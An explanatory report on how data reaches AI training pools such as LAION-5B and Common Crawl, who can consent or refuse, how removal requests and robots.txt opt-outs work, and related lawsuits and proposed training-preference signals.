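# Consent, provenance and removal in pooled data used to train AI models

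## How data reaches a model, and who can refuse

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that gets its abilities from examples. To train an image generator, a developer runs a very large number of captioned pictures through the program and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until it can turn a caption into a matching picture. Once trained, the program works without the pictures.

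Few developers gather all their training examples themselves. Many rely on a pool, a collection of data from many people or sources that one organization holds or indexes and others use. One such pool, LAION-5B, is a free list of 5.85 billion image links with captions that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. The makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all trained their models on parts of it. Other pools hold archived web pages, program code, voice recordings or patient records.

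An intermediary stands between the people the data comes from and the people who train models. Janssen and Singh (2022), in *Data intermediary*, reserve the term for a mediator between those who wish to make their data available and those who want to use it. A data trust, in which a steward manages data under a duty to the people it comes from, fits that definition, but LAION does not because it collected its links without asking anyone. Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing*, use the term more loosely and include Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives much of the public web. The looser sense suits AI training better because the people whose data fills the largest pools typically never offered it.

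### One photograph

In 2013 a surgeon photographed the face of a patient, an artist who goes by Lapine. She signed a form that allowed him to use the pictures privately. He died in 2018. At some point the pictures ended up on a website, and she does not know how. In September 2022 she uploaded a recent photo of herself to Have I Been Trained, a site that searches LAION-5B, and it returned two of the surgeon's before-and-after shots. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) confirmed this from her records, and its reporter found thousands of similar patient photos in the dataset.

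A picture passes through several stages between the clinic and a model. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a similar dataset, describes them. Someone uploads the picture to a website. An archiver, here Common Crawl, copies the page. A dataset maker, here LAION, extracts the image links and captions from the archive. LAION then downloaded each image, used software to check that the caption matched it, and kept the link and caption if it did. It did not keep the images in its dataset, so a developer who wants to train on them has to download them from the original websites. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, did this for a subset of the links. Lapine's pictures may or may not have been in that subset.

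Lapine is the data subject, the person the pictures are about. She probably does not own the copyright, which normally belongs first to whoever took the photograph. That makes the surgeon the rights holder, and presumably his heirs after him. Someone else owns the website.

Such a split is common. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) describes 190 photos of Australian children that the organisation's researchers found through LAION-5B. Children or their relatives had posted some of the photos, and schools or photographers hired by families had uploaded others. One showed two boys making funny faces in a still from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The video's creator had set it to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results, and YouTube's terms prohibit most harvesting of people's faces. The uploader and YouTube had each taken some precaution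 on the boys' behalf, but the picture still reached the dataset.

### Consent, licences and refusals

Consent is a data subject's free, specific and informed agreement to a use of data about them. Lapine's consent form, for example, covered only her surgeon's private use. A licence is a rights holder's permission to use a work on stated terms. The Creative Commons licence CC BY, for instance, lets anyone reuse a photograph if they credit its author. Neither can replace the other. A photographer can license a portrait that the sitter never agreed to have published, and a sitter's consent does not transfer the photographer's copyright.

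Permission can also be opt-in or opt-out, which determines whether data may be used when people stay silent. Under an opt-in, nobody may use the data until the person or company concerned agrees. *Le Monde*, for example, signed a contract that lets OpenAI use its articles. Under an opt-out, anyone may use the data until someone refuses. *The Guardian* has opted out by naming certain crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, in its robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch.

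European Union (EU) copyright rules allow anyone with lawful access to works to copy them for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis, unless the rights holder has opted out. Research organisations may do so for scientific purposes even if the rights holder has opted out. Under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data. A company may instead rely on its "legitimate interests", leaving the individual to object.

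The possible refusals along the route look like this for an image on a European website:

| Step | Who acts | Who can refuse, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the picture | Photographer | The data subject, by withholding or limiting consent |
| Uploading it | Uploader | The rights holder, by withholding a licence; the data subject, if anyone asks |
| Copying the page into an archive | Web archive | The website owner, through robots.txt, if the archive respects it |
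| Building the dataset | Dataset maker | The rights holder, by an opt-out that machines can read, except against scientific research; the data subject, by objecting or requesting erasure in some cases |
| Downloading the images | Developer | The website owner, by blocking crawlers or deleting the image |
| Training the model | Developer | The rights holder and the data subject, on the same legal grounds as against the dataset maker, if they learn of the training |

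After the upload, data subjects can have a say only if they first find out about it. Rights holders are in a stronger position in theory, but a German lawsuit shows that this can depend heavily on the website owner's wording.

The stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures through LAION's dataset in 2023 and asked for their removal. LAION replied that it held only links, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He sued over a copy of one photo that LAION had made in 2021 while checking its caption. LAION had copied the photo from a picture agency's website, whose terms banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke argued that the agency's ban should count as his own because the agency sold the photo for him, according to the judgment reproduced by Dalloz Actualité (2024).

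Kneschke lost in the regional court in 2024 and on appeal in December 2025. The appeal judges accepted that LAION had copied the photo without his consent or a licence from the agency. But they ruled that two exceptions covered the copy, according to a Federal Court of Justice press release translated by the picture-agency association CEPIC in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The first exception allows text and data mining unless the rights holder opts out in machine-readable form, and the judges found Kneschke had not shown that software could read a ban in plain language in 2021. The second lets research organisations mine works despite an opt-out, and the judges found that LAION qualified even though commercial developers can use its dataset.

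The case is now before the Federal Court of Justice, which is expected to rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The ruling may not settle the dispute, because Preiss (2026) reported after the September hearing, in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, that the judges looked ready to refer it to the EU's top court.

Even a legally sound opt-out helps only people who know that they need one. Hong and colleagues object that individuals must discover that a dataset contains their information and then get it removed themselves. Many of the photos of Brazilian children that Human Rights Watch (2024) investigated had been seen by few people and did not turn up in an ordinary web search. According to Human Rights Watch, LAION responded that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the internet, and that this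 was the most effective protection.

LAION's advice has some technical merit, because deleting the picture from the website breaks the link for everyone who tries to download it later, whereas deleting LAION's link leaves the picture online for the next crawler. But the advice works only if the family can get the website to act, and it does nothing about copies that developers have already made.

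### Provenance records and hashes

To respect a refusal, a developer has to be able to tell which pictures it applies to. A provenance record is information kept with data about its source, date of collection, licence and later changes. The C2PA standard, for example, lets a photographer embed a picture's origin, authorship and editing history in the file itself, along with a preference about AI training. Constantin and colleagues point out that anyone can strip such information from a file, and that plain text cannot carry it at all. A refusal in a website's robots.txt is even easier to lose, because it isn't copied with the image when someone posts it elsewhere.

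A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Identical files produce the same hash and a changed file produces a different one, so a hash can identify a picture without displaying it. A public registry could list the hashes of works whose owners have opted out, and a developer could compute a picture's hash and look it up. With an ordinary hash, the search would miss a copy that had been cropped or resized.

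Detailed records can help a dataset maker trace a photo to its source, but they can also help a stranger trace the person in it. One of the Brazilian photos showed a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the information embedded in the file gave both girls' names and the name and exact location of the hospital.

### Three reaches of removal

A request to remove data can apply to the pool, the copies others have already downloaded, or the models developers have already trained. Removing the data from one of these does not remove it from the others.

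Removal from the pool is the easiest to carry out, but not every pool operator agrees to it. When a friend of Lapine's asked LAION how to remove her pictures, the LAION engineer Romain Beaumont advised going to the hosting website and added, "We are not hosting any of these images." LAION offered Europeans a form for GDPR requests, but it covered only photos whose metadata contained the person's name. Lapine lived in California, and her name was not attached to the pictures. Two years later, LAION was more willing to remove the children's photos. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) reports that LAION had left the photos it knew of out of a new release of the dataset.

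Removing data from copies is harder because the pool's operator does not control them. Asked about Stability AI's copy of the dataset, Beaumont suggested that people could compile and share a list of unwanted links, and that developers "could decide to blacklist these samples", which leaves the decision to each developer. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory faced the same problem after finding images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B in 2023. They could only urge everyone who had built training sets from it to delete or clean them, Fortune (2023) reported.

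Training spreads the influence of each picture across the model's weights, mixed with that of all the others, so there is no file to delete. Human Rights Watch says that models trained on the earlier dataset "cannot forget" the children's photos. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, told Ars Technica that further training could already play down particular images, but he offered no plan to do this for people like Lapine. A developer can always train a new model without the disputed data, at the full cost of training. Methods that try to avoid that cost are called machine unlearning. The Stanford researchers proposed that download sites stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

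How much this last point matters depends on what a model retains. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers extracted more than a thousand training images from image generators, and they name Stable Diffusion and Imagen among the models that can produce near-copies. LAION's denial that models trained on its dataset could reproduce personal data verbatim therefore does not hold in general. The experiments do not show that any model can reproduce a particular child's photo or Lapine's.

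### What an outsider can check

In an audit, an outsider checks a claim against evidence that the party making the claim did not choose. Human Rights Watch did this when it looked for the 720 children's photos in LAION's new release and confirmed that they were gone. It would not have been an audit if LAION had sent a letter saying so or chosen a few entries for inspection. The check was possible because the dataset was public. The researchers had reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of the original dataset, so they could confirm only that the photos they had reported were gone. Most large developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot do even this limited check.

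What an audit can establish also depends on the kind of statement being audited. An accountability claim is a statement that the data was lawfully or fairly obtained and that someone is responsible for it. LAION made one in court when it argued that copyright law allowed it to download Kneschke's photo. An alignment claim is a statement that a model will behave as intended. A developer may try to support one by pointing to the training data, for example by saying that its model cannot classify people by race because the faces in the training pictures were blurred.

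Even when records show that faces were blurred, a conclusion about the model based on that blurring can be false. The makers of CommonPool, the dataset that Hong and colleagues audited, trained models on pictures with automatically blurred faces and found that the models classified race and gender well above chance. They suspected that the models were using cues outside the face or that the blurring had missed some faces. The audit later estimated that it had missed at least 100 million. Conversely, Lapine's consent plainly did not cover an AI dataset, but Ars Technica saw no sign that anyone could generate her face with the technology of the time. Accountability claims need evidence about people, permissions and files, and alignment claims also need tests of the model.

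Pools differ widely on all these points, and four questions bring out the differences:

1. Who agreed, and to what use?
2. What record exists of the data's source, its licence and any refusal, and does it stay with the data when someone copies it?
3. How far does removal reach: the pool, the downloaded copies or the trained models?
4. Who can check the answers, and with what evidence?

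## Common Crawl: removal requests to a web archive

LAION extracted its image links from Common Crawl, but AI developers have used the archive mostly for text. The American entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl, which gives its data to anyone for free. The organisation says it was founded in 2007 and that its archive holds over 300 billion pages. It publishes a new instalment, called a crawl, about once a month. According to its blog, the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes (about 408 terabytes) of uncompressed content.

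Common Crawl was the main source of text for GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model whose successor became the basis of ChatGPT. *The New York Times* said in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the archive made up 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). Developers rarely publish such figures for their current models.

### From web page to training text

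Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, requests a page much as a browser would and saves what the website sends back. Each request includes the crawler's name, and Common Crawl publishes the internet addresses it uses, so website owners can tell real CCBot requests from fake ones. Owners who don't want these visits can refuse them in their site's robots.txt file.

Unlike a browser, CCBot does not run a page's code. Many newspaper sites send the full article first and then run code that checks whether the reader subscribes, so CCBot saves the article without running the check, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, in its account of an investigation by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*. Common Crawl's executive director rejects the charge that it evades paywalls, writing in *Setting the Record Straight* that the crawler does not log in to any website or use any method designed to get around access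 restrictions (Skrenta, 2025). Both accounts can be true, because a site may send CCBot the full article without the crawler doing either of these things.

Common Crawl packs the saved pages into WARC files, a format that libraries and other web archives also use. A WARC file is a long sequence of records. The record for a page starts with a header that gives the page's address (URL), the time of the visit, the record's length and a hash of the content, followed by what the website sent. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the August 2026 crawl fills 100,000 of these files, which take up 84.78 TiB when compressed. On average, each file holds about 21,000 pages and takes up a little under a gigabyte.

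A separate index has one row for each page, with a pointer to the page's bytes in the WARC file, as *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* explains. Users can look up a single page in the index and fetch only its bytes. They can also process the whole crawl without the index by downloading the list of files and working through them one by one.

To make training text, a developer first extracts the words from each page's code. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version of each crawl, though some developers prefer to extract the text from the WARC files themselves. The developer then filters the pages. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* describes two common methods. One keeps only pages that resemble those in a reference collection, such as a set of pages that Reddit users voted up. The other discards every page that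 contains a word from a list of obscenities. Developers usually remove duplicates as well.

Many users of Common Crawl publish new datasets derived from it. These include FineWeb, DCLM, Google's C4 and more than 50 others. PPC Land reports that people have downloaded these datasets tens of millions of times.

### Three years of removal requests

*The New York Times* asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove the *Times* articles it had collected. That November Charlie Stadtlander, a spokesman for the paper, said it was "pleased that Common Crawl complied". In its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed at the end of 2023, the *Times* counted at least 16 million records from its websites in the archive.

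The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. Within weeks, the Alliance announced in *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* (2024) that Common Crawl had stopped copying a number of Danish news sites and would review its existing datasets to remove their articles. In December, Common Crawl's attorney wrote to the Alliance that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers heard that removal was 50, then 70, then 80 percent complete.

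Reisner published his investigation on 4 November 2025. He had searched the archive's files and found that they still contained many articles from the *Times*, the Danish publishers and others. The storage system records when each file was last modified, and he found no content file modified since 2016. (New crawls add files without changing old ones.) If these records are right, Common Crawl had not deleted any articles from its published files in that time.

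Reisner also found that the search tool on Common Crawl's website gave false results. A search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained *Times* articles. More than 1,000 other domains produced the same error in several crawls, and most belonged to publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *The Atlantic* itself. At least one publisher told him it had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone. Even after he told the *Times* what he had found, Stadtlander said the paper understood that Common Crawl had "deleted the majority" of its content.

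A Dutch case shows how the wording can mislead. In November 2025, the anti-piracy group BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing over two million Dutch news articles, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), BREIN instead wrote that Common Crawl had made them "inaccessible". Skrenta uses the same word for pages that Common Crawl has hidden from its search tools, so the articles may well still be in the files.

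News/Media Alliance, a trade body for US publishers, told Skrenta in a letter of 29 April 2026 that some members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier "to no avail". In the letter, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), it asked him to remove articles swiftly on request, ban the use of the archive for AI and state publicly that Common Crawl does not own the content and cannot authorize its use. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that twenty publishers, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*, had opted out of the archive.

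In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter through its lawyer. It demanded that Common Crawl stop "scraping, retaining, or sharing" its members' protected content and remove what the datasets already held. Digital Content Next went further than the Alliance had, alleging that Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed it was complying, then cited technical costs after long delays. Its lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. They also argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", meaning that Common Crawl should have asked permission first.

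Skrenta declined to comment on that letter, Tobitt reports. Common Crawl has since announced several new crawls on its blog but has posted no reply there to either trade body. The blog also describes an experiment, begun with the April 2026 crawl, in which Common Crawl distributes copies through the AI platform Hugging Face as well as Amazon's storage service, so a full deletion would now have to cover both. In November 2026, the *Times* and three other US papers sued another intermediary, Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, accusing it of selling scraped articles to AI firms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*.

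### Hiding a page and deleting it

Skrenta replied to *The Atlantic* on the day its article appeared. He said that WARC files are "immutable" and that Common Crawl cannot edit them after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, the foundation therefore leaves the URLs out of later crawls and makes the old captures inaccessible through its public tools and indices. He called this standard practice in large-scale web archiving.

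He also defended the search tool, writing that it was designed for efficient search and that "no captures" reflects how Common Crawl generates its index, "not what is stored internally". He explained the slow progress by saying that a small team looks after many petabytes, and that nobody at Common Crawl had ever claimed removal was "instantaneous or complete". He added that the foundation had made the requested changes in every case, as far as it technically could.

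This concedes Reisner's main finding, which is that the articles are still in the files. Hiding an index entry is like taking a card out of a library catalogue and leaving the book on an open shelf. It hinders someone looking for one article, but a developer who processes a whole crawl never needs the catalogue. The three possible measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Later crawls | Public index | Files already published | Copies others have made |
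|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the website out of later crawls | Pages absent | Old entries remain | Pages remain | Pages remain |
| Hide the index entries | No effect | Entries hidden | Pages remain | Pages remain |
| Rewrite the files | No effect | Needs rebuilding or correcting | Pages deleted | Pages remain |

Common Crawl offers the first two. Whether it could offer the third depends on what "cannot" means. A WARC file can be changed. A program could delete a page by copying every other record into a new file and replacing the old file with it. As the News/Media Alliance pointed out, Common Crawl also reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content "at any time and for any reason".

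Rewriting would still be a lot of work. Deleting a record shifts every later record in the file, so the index points to the wrong bytes until someone rebuilds it. Common Crawl could avoid this by overwriting the record with a placeholder of the same length. Either way, it would also have to find and remove the article in the plain-text files, and repeat the job for every crawl that had captured it.

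The amount of work depends on how many files contain the unwanted pages. In the worst case, with one unwanted page in each of the 100,000 WARC files, Common Crawl would have to replace all 85 TiB of the August 2026 crawl to remove one page in 21,000. But it could handle requests in batches, since replacing a file takes about as much work for fifty pages as for one. Skrenta has a fair case that immediate deletion is impractical for a small organisation, but he has not shown that periodic deletion is impossible.

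His reply is weakest on the percentages. If nobody can delete anything from a WARC file, the attorney's statement that half of the Danish content "has been removed" from the "data archive" cannot have meant deletion from those files. The attorney may have been counting hidden index entries. Reisner asked Skrenta where the figures of 50, 70 and 80 percent came from but got no answer. A figure of 50 percent does not imply that removal was complete, but a publisher would naturally take it to mean that half the articles were gone.

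Reisner had also suggested that Common Crawl was growing closer to the AI industry. Elbaz's family foundation paid for nearly all of Common Crawl's work for 15 years. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $100,000. Skrenta called such gifts "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". The News/Media Alliance calculated from tax filings that over 60 percent of the money donated in 2024 came from donors tied to leading AI companies or data brokers.

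The Alliance compared gifts from donors tied to the industry, a group it defined fairly loosely, with other gifts. Skrenta compared them with Common Crawl's running costs, which he put at "millions of dollars". Both figures can be right only if Common Crawl covers much of its costs from something other than the year's donations, such as savings. Skrenta also wrote that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes, and the Alliance offered no evidence in its letter that one does.

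### The opt-out registry

In September 2025, some weeks before Reisner's article, Common Crawl began publishing a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many people who download the archive did not know about these requests and that it wanted to alert them. The registry names the publishers and their web domains. By June 2026 it included the BBC, *The Guardian*, Reuters and *Le Monde*, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covered more than 900 news websites.

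Developers who want to respect these refusals can easily use the list. Every record in the archive includes a URL, so a short program can skip all pages from the listed domains, including pages crawled before the request. This would achieve much of what the publishers want for future models without anyone rewriting the archive's files.

Nothing obliges a developer to leave out the material listed in Common Crawl's registry of exclusion requests. Common Crawl describes this material as content whose owners asked "to be excluded from our crawls", which refers to its own conduct. The News/Media Alliance complained that the registry contains no instruction to users to leave the content alone, and that the link to it is one of 27 at the bottom of the home page.

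The terms of use don't ban AI training either. They require users to indemnify Common Crawl, which means covering its losses if, for example, a publisher brings a copyright claim over a model trained on the archive. The Alliance reads this as an invitation to train, though it could equally be ordinary legal caution. On both readings, the terms deal with who pays after a dispute and leave the developer to decide whose articles to use.

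In a 2024 report for Mozilla, the researcher Stefan Baack suggested requiring anyone who uses the archive's content to credit it. Publishers could then trace their work into later datasets and models more easily. Skrenta told Reisner that he had read the report and did not plan to follow the suggestion. "We can't police that whole thing," he said. "It's not our job."

The registry also works by domain, which suits a newspaper better than a person. If a blog copies a newspaper article, the filter misses the copy because it is under the blog's address. Lapine, the artist whose medical photographs were found in LAION-5B, could not have used such a list to block the site that showed them, because the site was not hers.

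### A stable record or an erasable one

The archive is an unusually good provenance record. It shows where and when Common Crawl captured each page, and the hash lets anyone check that a copy is unaltered. Each crawl includes the robots.txt files that CCBot fetched, so an outsider can look up what a website allowed at the time. The crawler's code is also public.

Common Crawl also documents its mistakes without altering old files. Before March 2025, for example, CCBot cut off any content longer than one mebibyte (about a million bytes). Common Crawl raised the limit to five mebibytes for later crawls and published a notice about the older ones.

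Common Crawl records the URL where it found each page, but has no field for the text's owner or licence. C4 and FineWeb, which are built from Common Crawl, keep each page's URL beside its text, so people can still search them for a given newspaper, but a model trained on them contains no such list of URLs.

Publishers have benefited from the archive's stability even as they object to it. Reisner could test Common Crawl's assurances because the files were public and their modification dates were visible. The *Times* could count its articles for the same reason. If Common Crawl had quietly deleted those articles in 2023, it would have been harder to show what OpenAI could have taken from the archive.

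Researchers depend on that stability too. C4 comes from the April 2019 crawl, and anyone who wants to check how Google filtered it needs the same pages Google started with. If Common Crawl deleted pages on request, two people who downloaded that crawl in different years would get different data under the same name. Without a list of the changes, neither could tell whether an article was missing because of a copyright request, a technical fault or an attempt to hide something.

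Yet a rule against removing anything from the archive makes every mistake permanent. If a family gets a child's photo and name taken off a website after CCBot has crawled the page, the caption will still be in the old crawl.

Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* proposes that AI developers support separate intermediaries to filter Common Crawl openly and keep the filters up to date. This could ease the conflict, because developers could train on a filtered edition that left out whatever the registry lists, while the original stayed intact for research. But the filtered edition would protect people only if the original, which anyone can now download, were harder to get.

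Another option is to replace the text with a marker, which could keep the URL, capture date, hash and removal date. An auditor could then confirm that a file had changed only where Common Crawl said it had, and a publisher who found an old copy of the article could match it to the hash. This would suit newspapers, whose URLs are no secret, better than private people. A URL can itself contain a person's name, and a public list of removed pages would show strangers where to look.

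## Robots.txt and the signals against AI training

Website owners can keep Common Crawl's crawler away by naming it in robots.txt, but AI developers also run crawlers of their own. Robots.txt is a plain text file at a fixed address on each site, such as example.com/robots.txt. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/press/

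User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

Each group of lines starts with the name of a crawler. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, may not fetch anything from the site, because its rule disallows every path that begins with a slash, and all paths do. CCBot may not fetch anything in the archive folder except the press pages, because the longest matching rule takes precedence. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name.

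The robots.txt convention dates from the 1990s, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as a standard in 2022. It depends on crawler operators cooperating. A crawler that ignores the file still gets the page, unless the site's owner blocks it on the server.

### Why a list of names falls short

A site owner can refuse a crawler by name only if they know it exists. OpenAI introduced GPTBot in 2023, so nobody could have listed it in 2022. A ban on all crawlers, written with an asterisk, would cover new ones, but it would also exclude any search engine the owner forgot to exempt.

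Even a complete list would be a poor guide to what the owner objects to, since one crawler can serve several uses. CCBot gathers pages for both linguists and AI developers, so an owner who blocks it refuses both. Google partly addresses this with Google-Extended, a name that doesn't belong to any crawler. As PPC Land explains, it controls whether Google may use the pages it crawls to train its Gemini models and to ground Gemini's answers. Grounding means looking up content when a user asks a question and giving it to the model. An owner can't use Google-Extended to refuse training while still allowing grounding.

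Robots.txt is also set by the website owner, who may be neither the author of a work nor the person in it. Neither the photographer Robert Kneschke nor Lapine controlled the site that showed the disputed pictures. OpenAI conceded in a position paper that robots.txt is "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears.

### How refusals spread

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced the growth of these refusals across about 14,000 web domains. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public text datasets derived from Common Crawl. This gave about 3,950 domains after removing duplicates, and they drew another 10,000 at random from the domains that all three datasets share. They then looked up each domain's robots.txt and terms of service in the Wayback Machine,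 a web archive, month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

They then estimated how much of the text came from domains that fully blocked at least one of the crawlers run by five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. They measured the text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Across the three datasets, the restricted share rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year. It rose fastest among news sites, from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent.

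A domain counts as restricted in these figures even if it refuses only one organisation, so they overstate how much text was closed to any particular developer. In the largest domains of C4, OpenAI's crawlers were completely banned from 25.9 percent of the text, Anthropic's from 13.3 percent and Meta's from 4.1 percent. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many owners did not know about the less prominent crawlers or could not keep their lists up to date. On 4.5 percent of websites, robots.txt disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not ClaudeBot, Anthropic's actual crawler.

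About 45 percent of C4's text came from domains whose terms of service restricted crawling or AI use, compared with about 5 percent from domains with a complete ban in robots.txt. The estimate for terms of service has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and part of the gap comes from counting only complete bans in robots.txt. Robots.txt can only allow or block a crawler's access to a given path, while terms of service can allow research but forbid commercial use, or forbid only the building of a competing product. However, most crawlers do not read terms of service.

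These figures are more than two years old. Longpre and colleagues forecast that complete bans would cover another 2 to 4 percent of the text by April 2025. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) checked robots.txt on the 50 domains that host the most pictures in a sample of CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion image links and captions. Files that named GPTBot blocked it completely for 93 percent of the pictures they covered, while none that named Google's image-search crawler blocked that crawler completely. Most of these sites' owners evidently wanted search engines to find their pictures and AI developers to stay away.

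Yet a developer who trains on CommonPool usually downloads the pictures with an ordinary script that is not identified as GPTBot or ClaudeBot. Only the asterisk rule applies to such a script, and where there was one, it banned all bots for just 3.9 percent of the pictures. A host can therefore ban every well-known AI crawler and still have its pictures used to train a model, without the script breaking any rule in the file.

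*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites a count by the firm ScalePost, which tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15 percent of these were for robots.txt. That share is easy to misread, because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch many pages. It still amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for each property. The count does not measure whether the crawlers obeyed the file.

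### Refusals outside robots.txt

Publishers have at least ten technical ways to refuse AI training, according to *AI preferences and opt-out signals* from the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. Some apply to a whole site, while others are sent with the response to a single request or embedded in an image file, and they sometimes conflict. In March 2026 the IPTC was recommending thirteen techniques.

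Lee and colleagues tested what this variety means for a dataset. They took a small edition of CommonPool, kept the pictures with English captions and managed to download 4.8 million of them. They searched the captions for copyright notices, used text-recognition software to find them in the pictures, and read the copyright field in each file's metadata. They also checked a random sample for watermarks by hand and read the terms of service of the 50 largest hosts.

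| Sign of a possible refusal | Pictures checked | Share with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption | 4.8 million | 0.22% |
| Copyright notice visible in the picture | 4.8 million | 0.09% |
| Copyright field in the metadata | 4.8 million | 2.27% |
| Watermark | 955 | 11% |
| Host's terms prohibit scraping | 2.1 million | 60% |

The three searches for copyright information found 123,096 pictures in total, at most 747 of them in more than one search. A developer who filtered out pictures with a notice in the caption would therefore have missed over 90 percent of the total. Lee and colleagues found almost the same shares in an edition ten times as large, and estimate from it that about 122 million pictures in the full list carry copyright information.

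Watermarks are more common but harder for software to find. On web pictures, the best of the four detectors missed about 40 percent of the watermarks, and roughly half of the pictures it flagged had none. It often mistook other text in a picture for a watermark.

These signals don't measure how many people refused AI training. A copyright notice shows that someone owns the work, but the owner may be happy to license it. Nearly half of the pictures behind the 60 percent figure are stored with hosting or delivery services such as Amazon's, whose terms may not reflect the wishes of the website that showed the picture. Lee and colleagues want a single, common way to state consent. They prefer an opt-in because many people do not know that anyone is collecting their pictures.

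### The opt-out in EU copyright law

In the European Union, a rights holder's refusal can have legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive creates a general exception for text and data mining, but rights holders can opt out of it. For works on the open web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Article 3 creates a separate exception for research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, which applies even if the rights holder has opted out.

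A central issue in Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION was the meaning of "machine-readable". The Hamburg regional court dismissed the case in 2024 under the research exception, but added that it was inclined to treat the picture agency's plain-English ban as machine-readable because modern AI can understand ordinary language.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court was stricter on 10 December 2025, because it judged the ban by what software could read in 2021. The ruling leaves open whether the same ban would count today, when a language model can easily interpret it. Kneschke's side can point to the directive's preamble, which lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means. But a crawler that visits billions of pages needs a signal it can read without guesswork or much computation. The answer matters because many more websites restrict crawling in their terms than in robots.txt.

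Because the appeal court also applied the research exception, LAION could lawfully have copied this photo even if the opt-out had been valid. A company that downloads images through LAION's links is not automatically covered by that exception and needs its own legal basis for the copies it makes. If it relies on Article 4, it must still respect a valid opt-out. The court ruled only on the copy LAION made to compare the photo with its caption, so it did not have to decide whether training a model on the photo would need permission.

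The Federal Court of Justice is due to decide Kneschke's further appeal on 17 December. If the judges refer the case to the EU's top court, a final answer will probably take at least another year.

### A signal that names the use

On 30 October 2026 Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a way to refuse AI training without listing any crawlers. Kevin Kelley works on standards at Anthropic. In place of a crawler's name, the website owner writes the name of a use:

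```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This example from the draft refuses training on the whole site except for the press kit. The rest of robots.txt works as before. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a ban under `User-agent: *` does not count as a refusal of training, and that a file without the new group expresses no preference. Owners who want to use the signal therefore have to add it, even if they already refuse a dozen AI crawlers by name.

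Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the same day, but the four companies did not agree on a common start. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, collected their statements:

| Company | When it will follow the signal | How it fits with the company's other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Adds a separate setting for grounding |
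| Google | "Early 2027" | Also refuses Gemini grounding, unless the site has its own rule for Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Existing rules for its crawlers stay in force |
| Anthropic | Has begun building support, but gave no date | Not stated |

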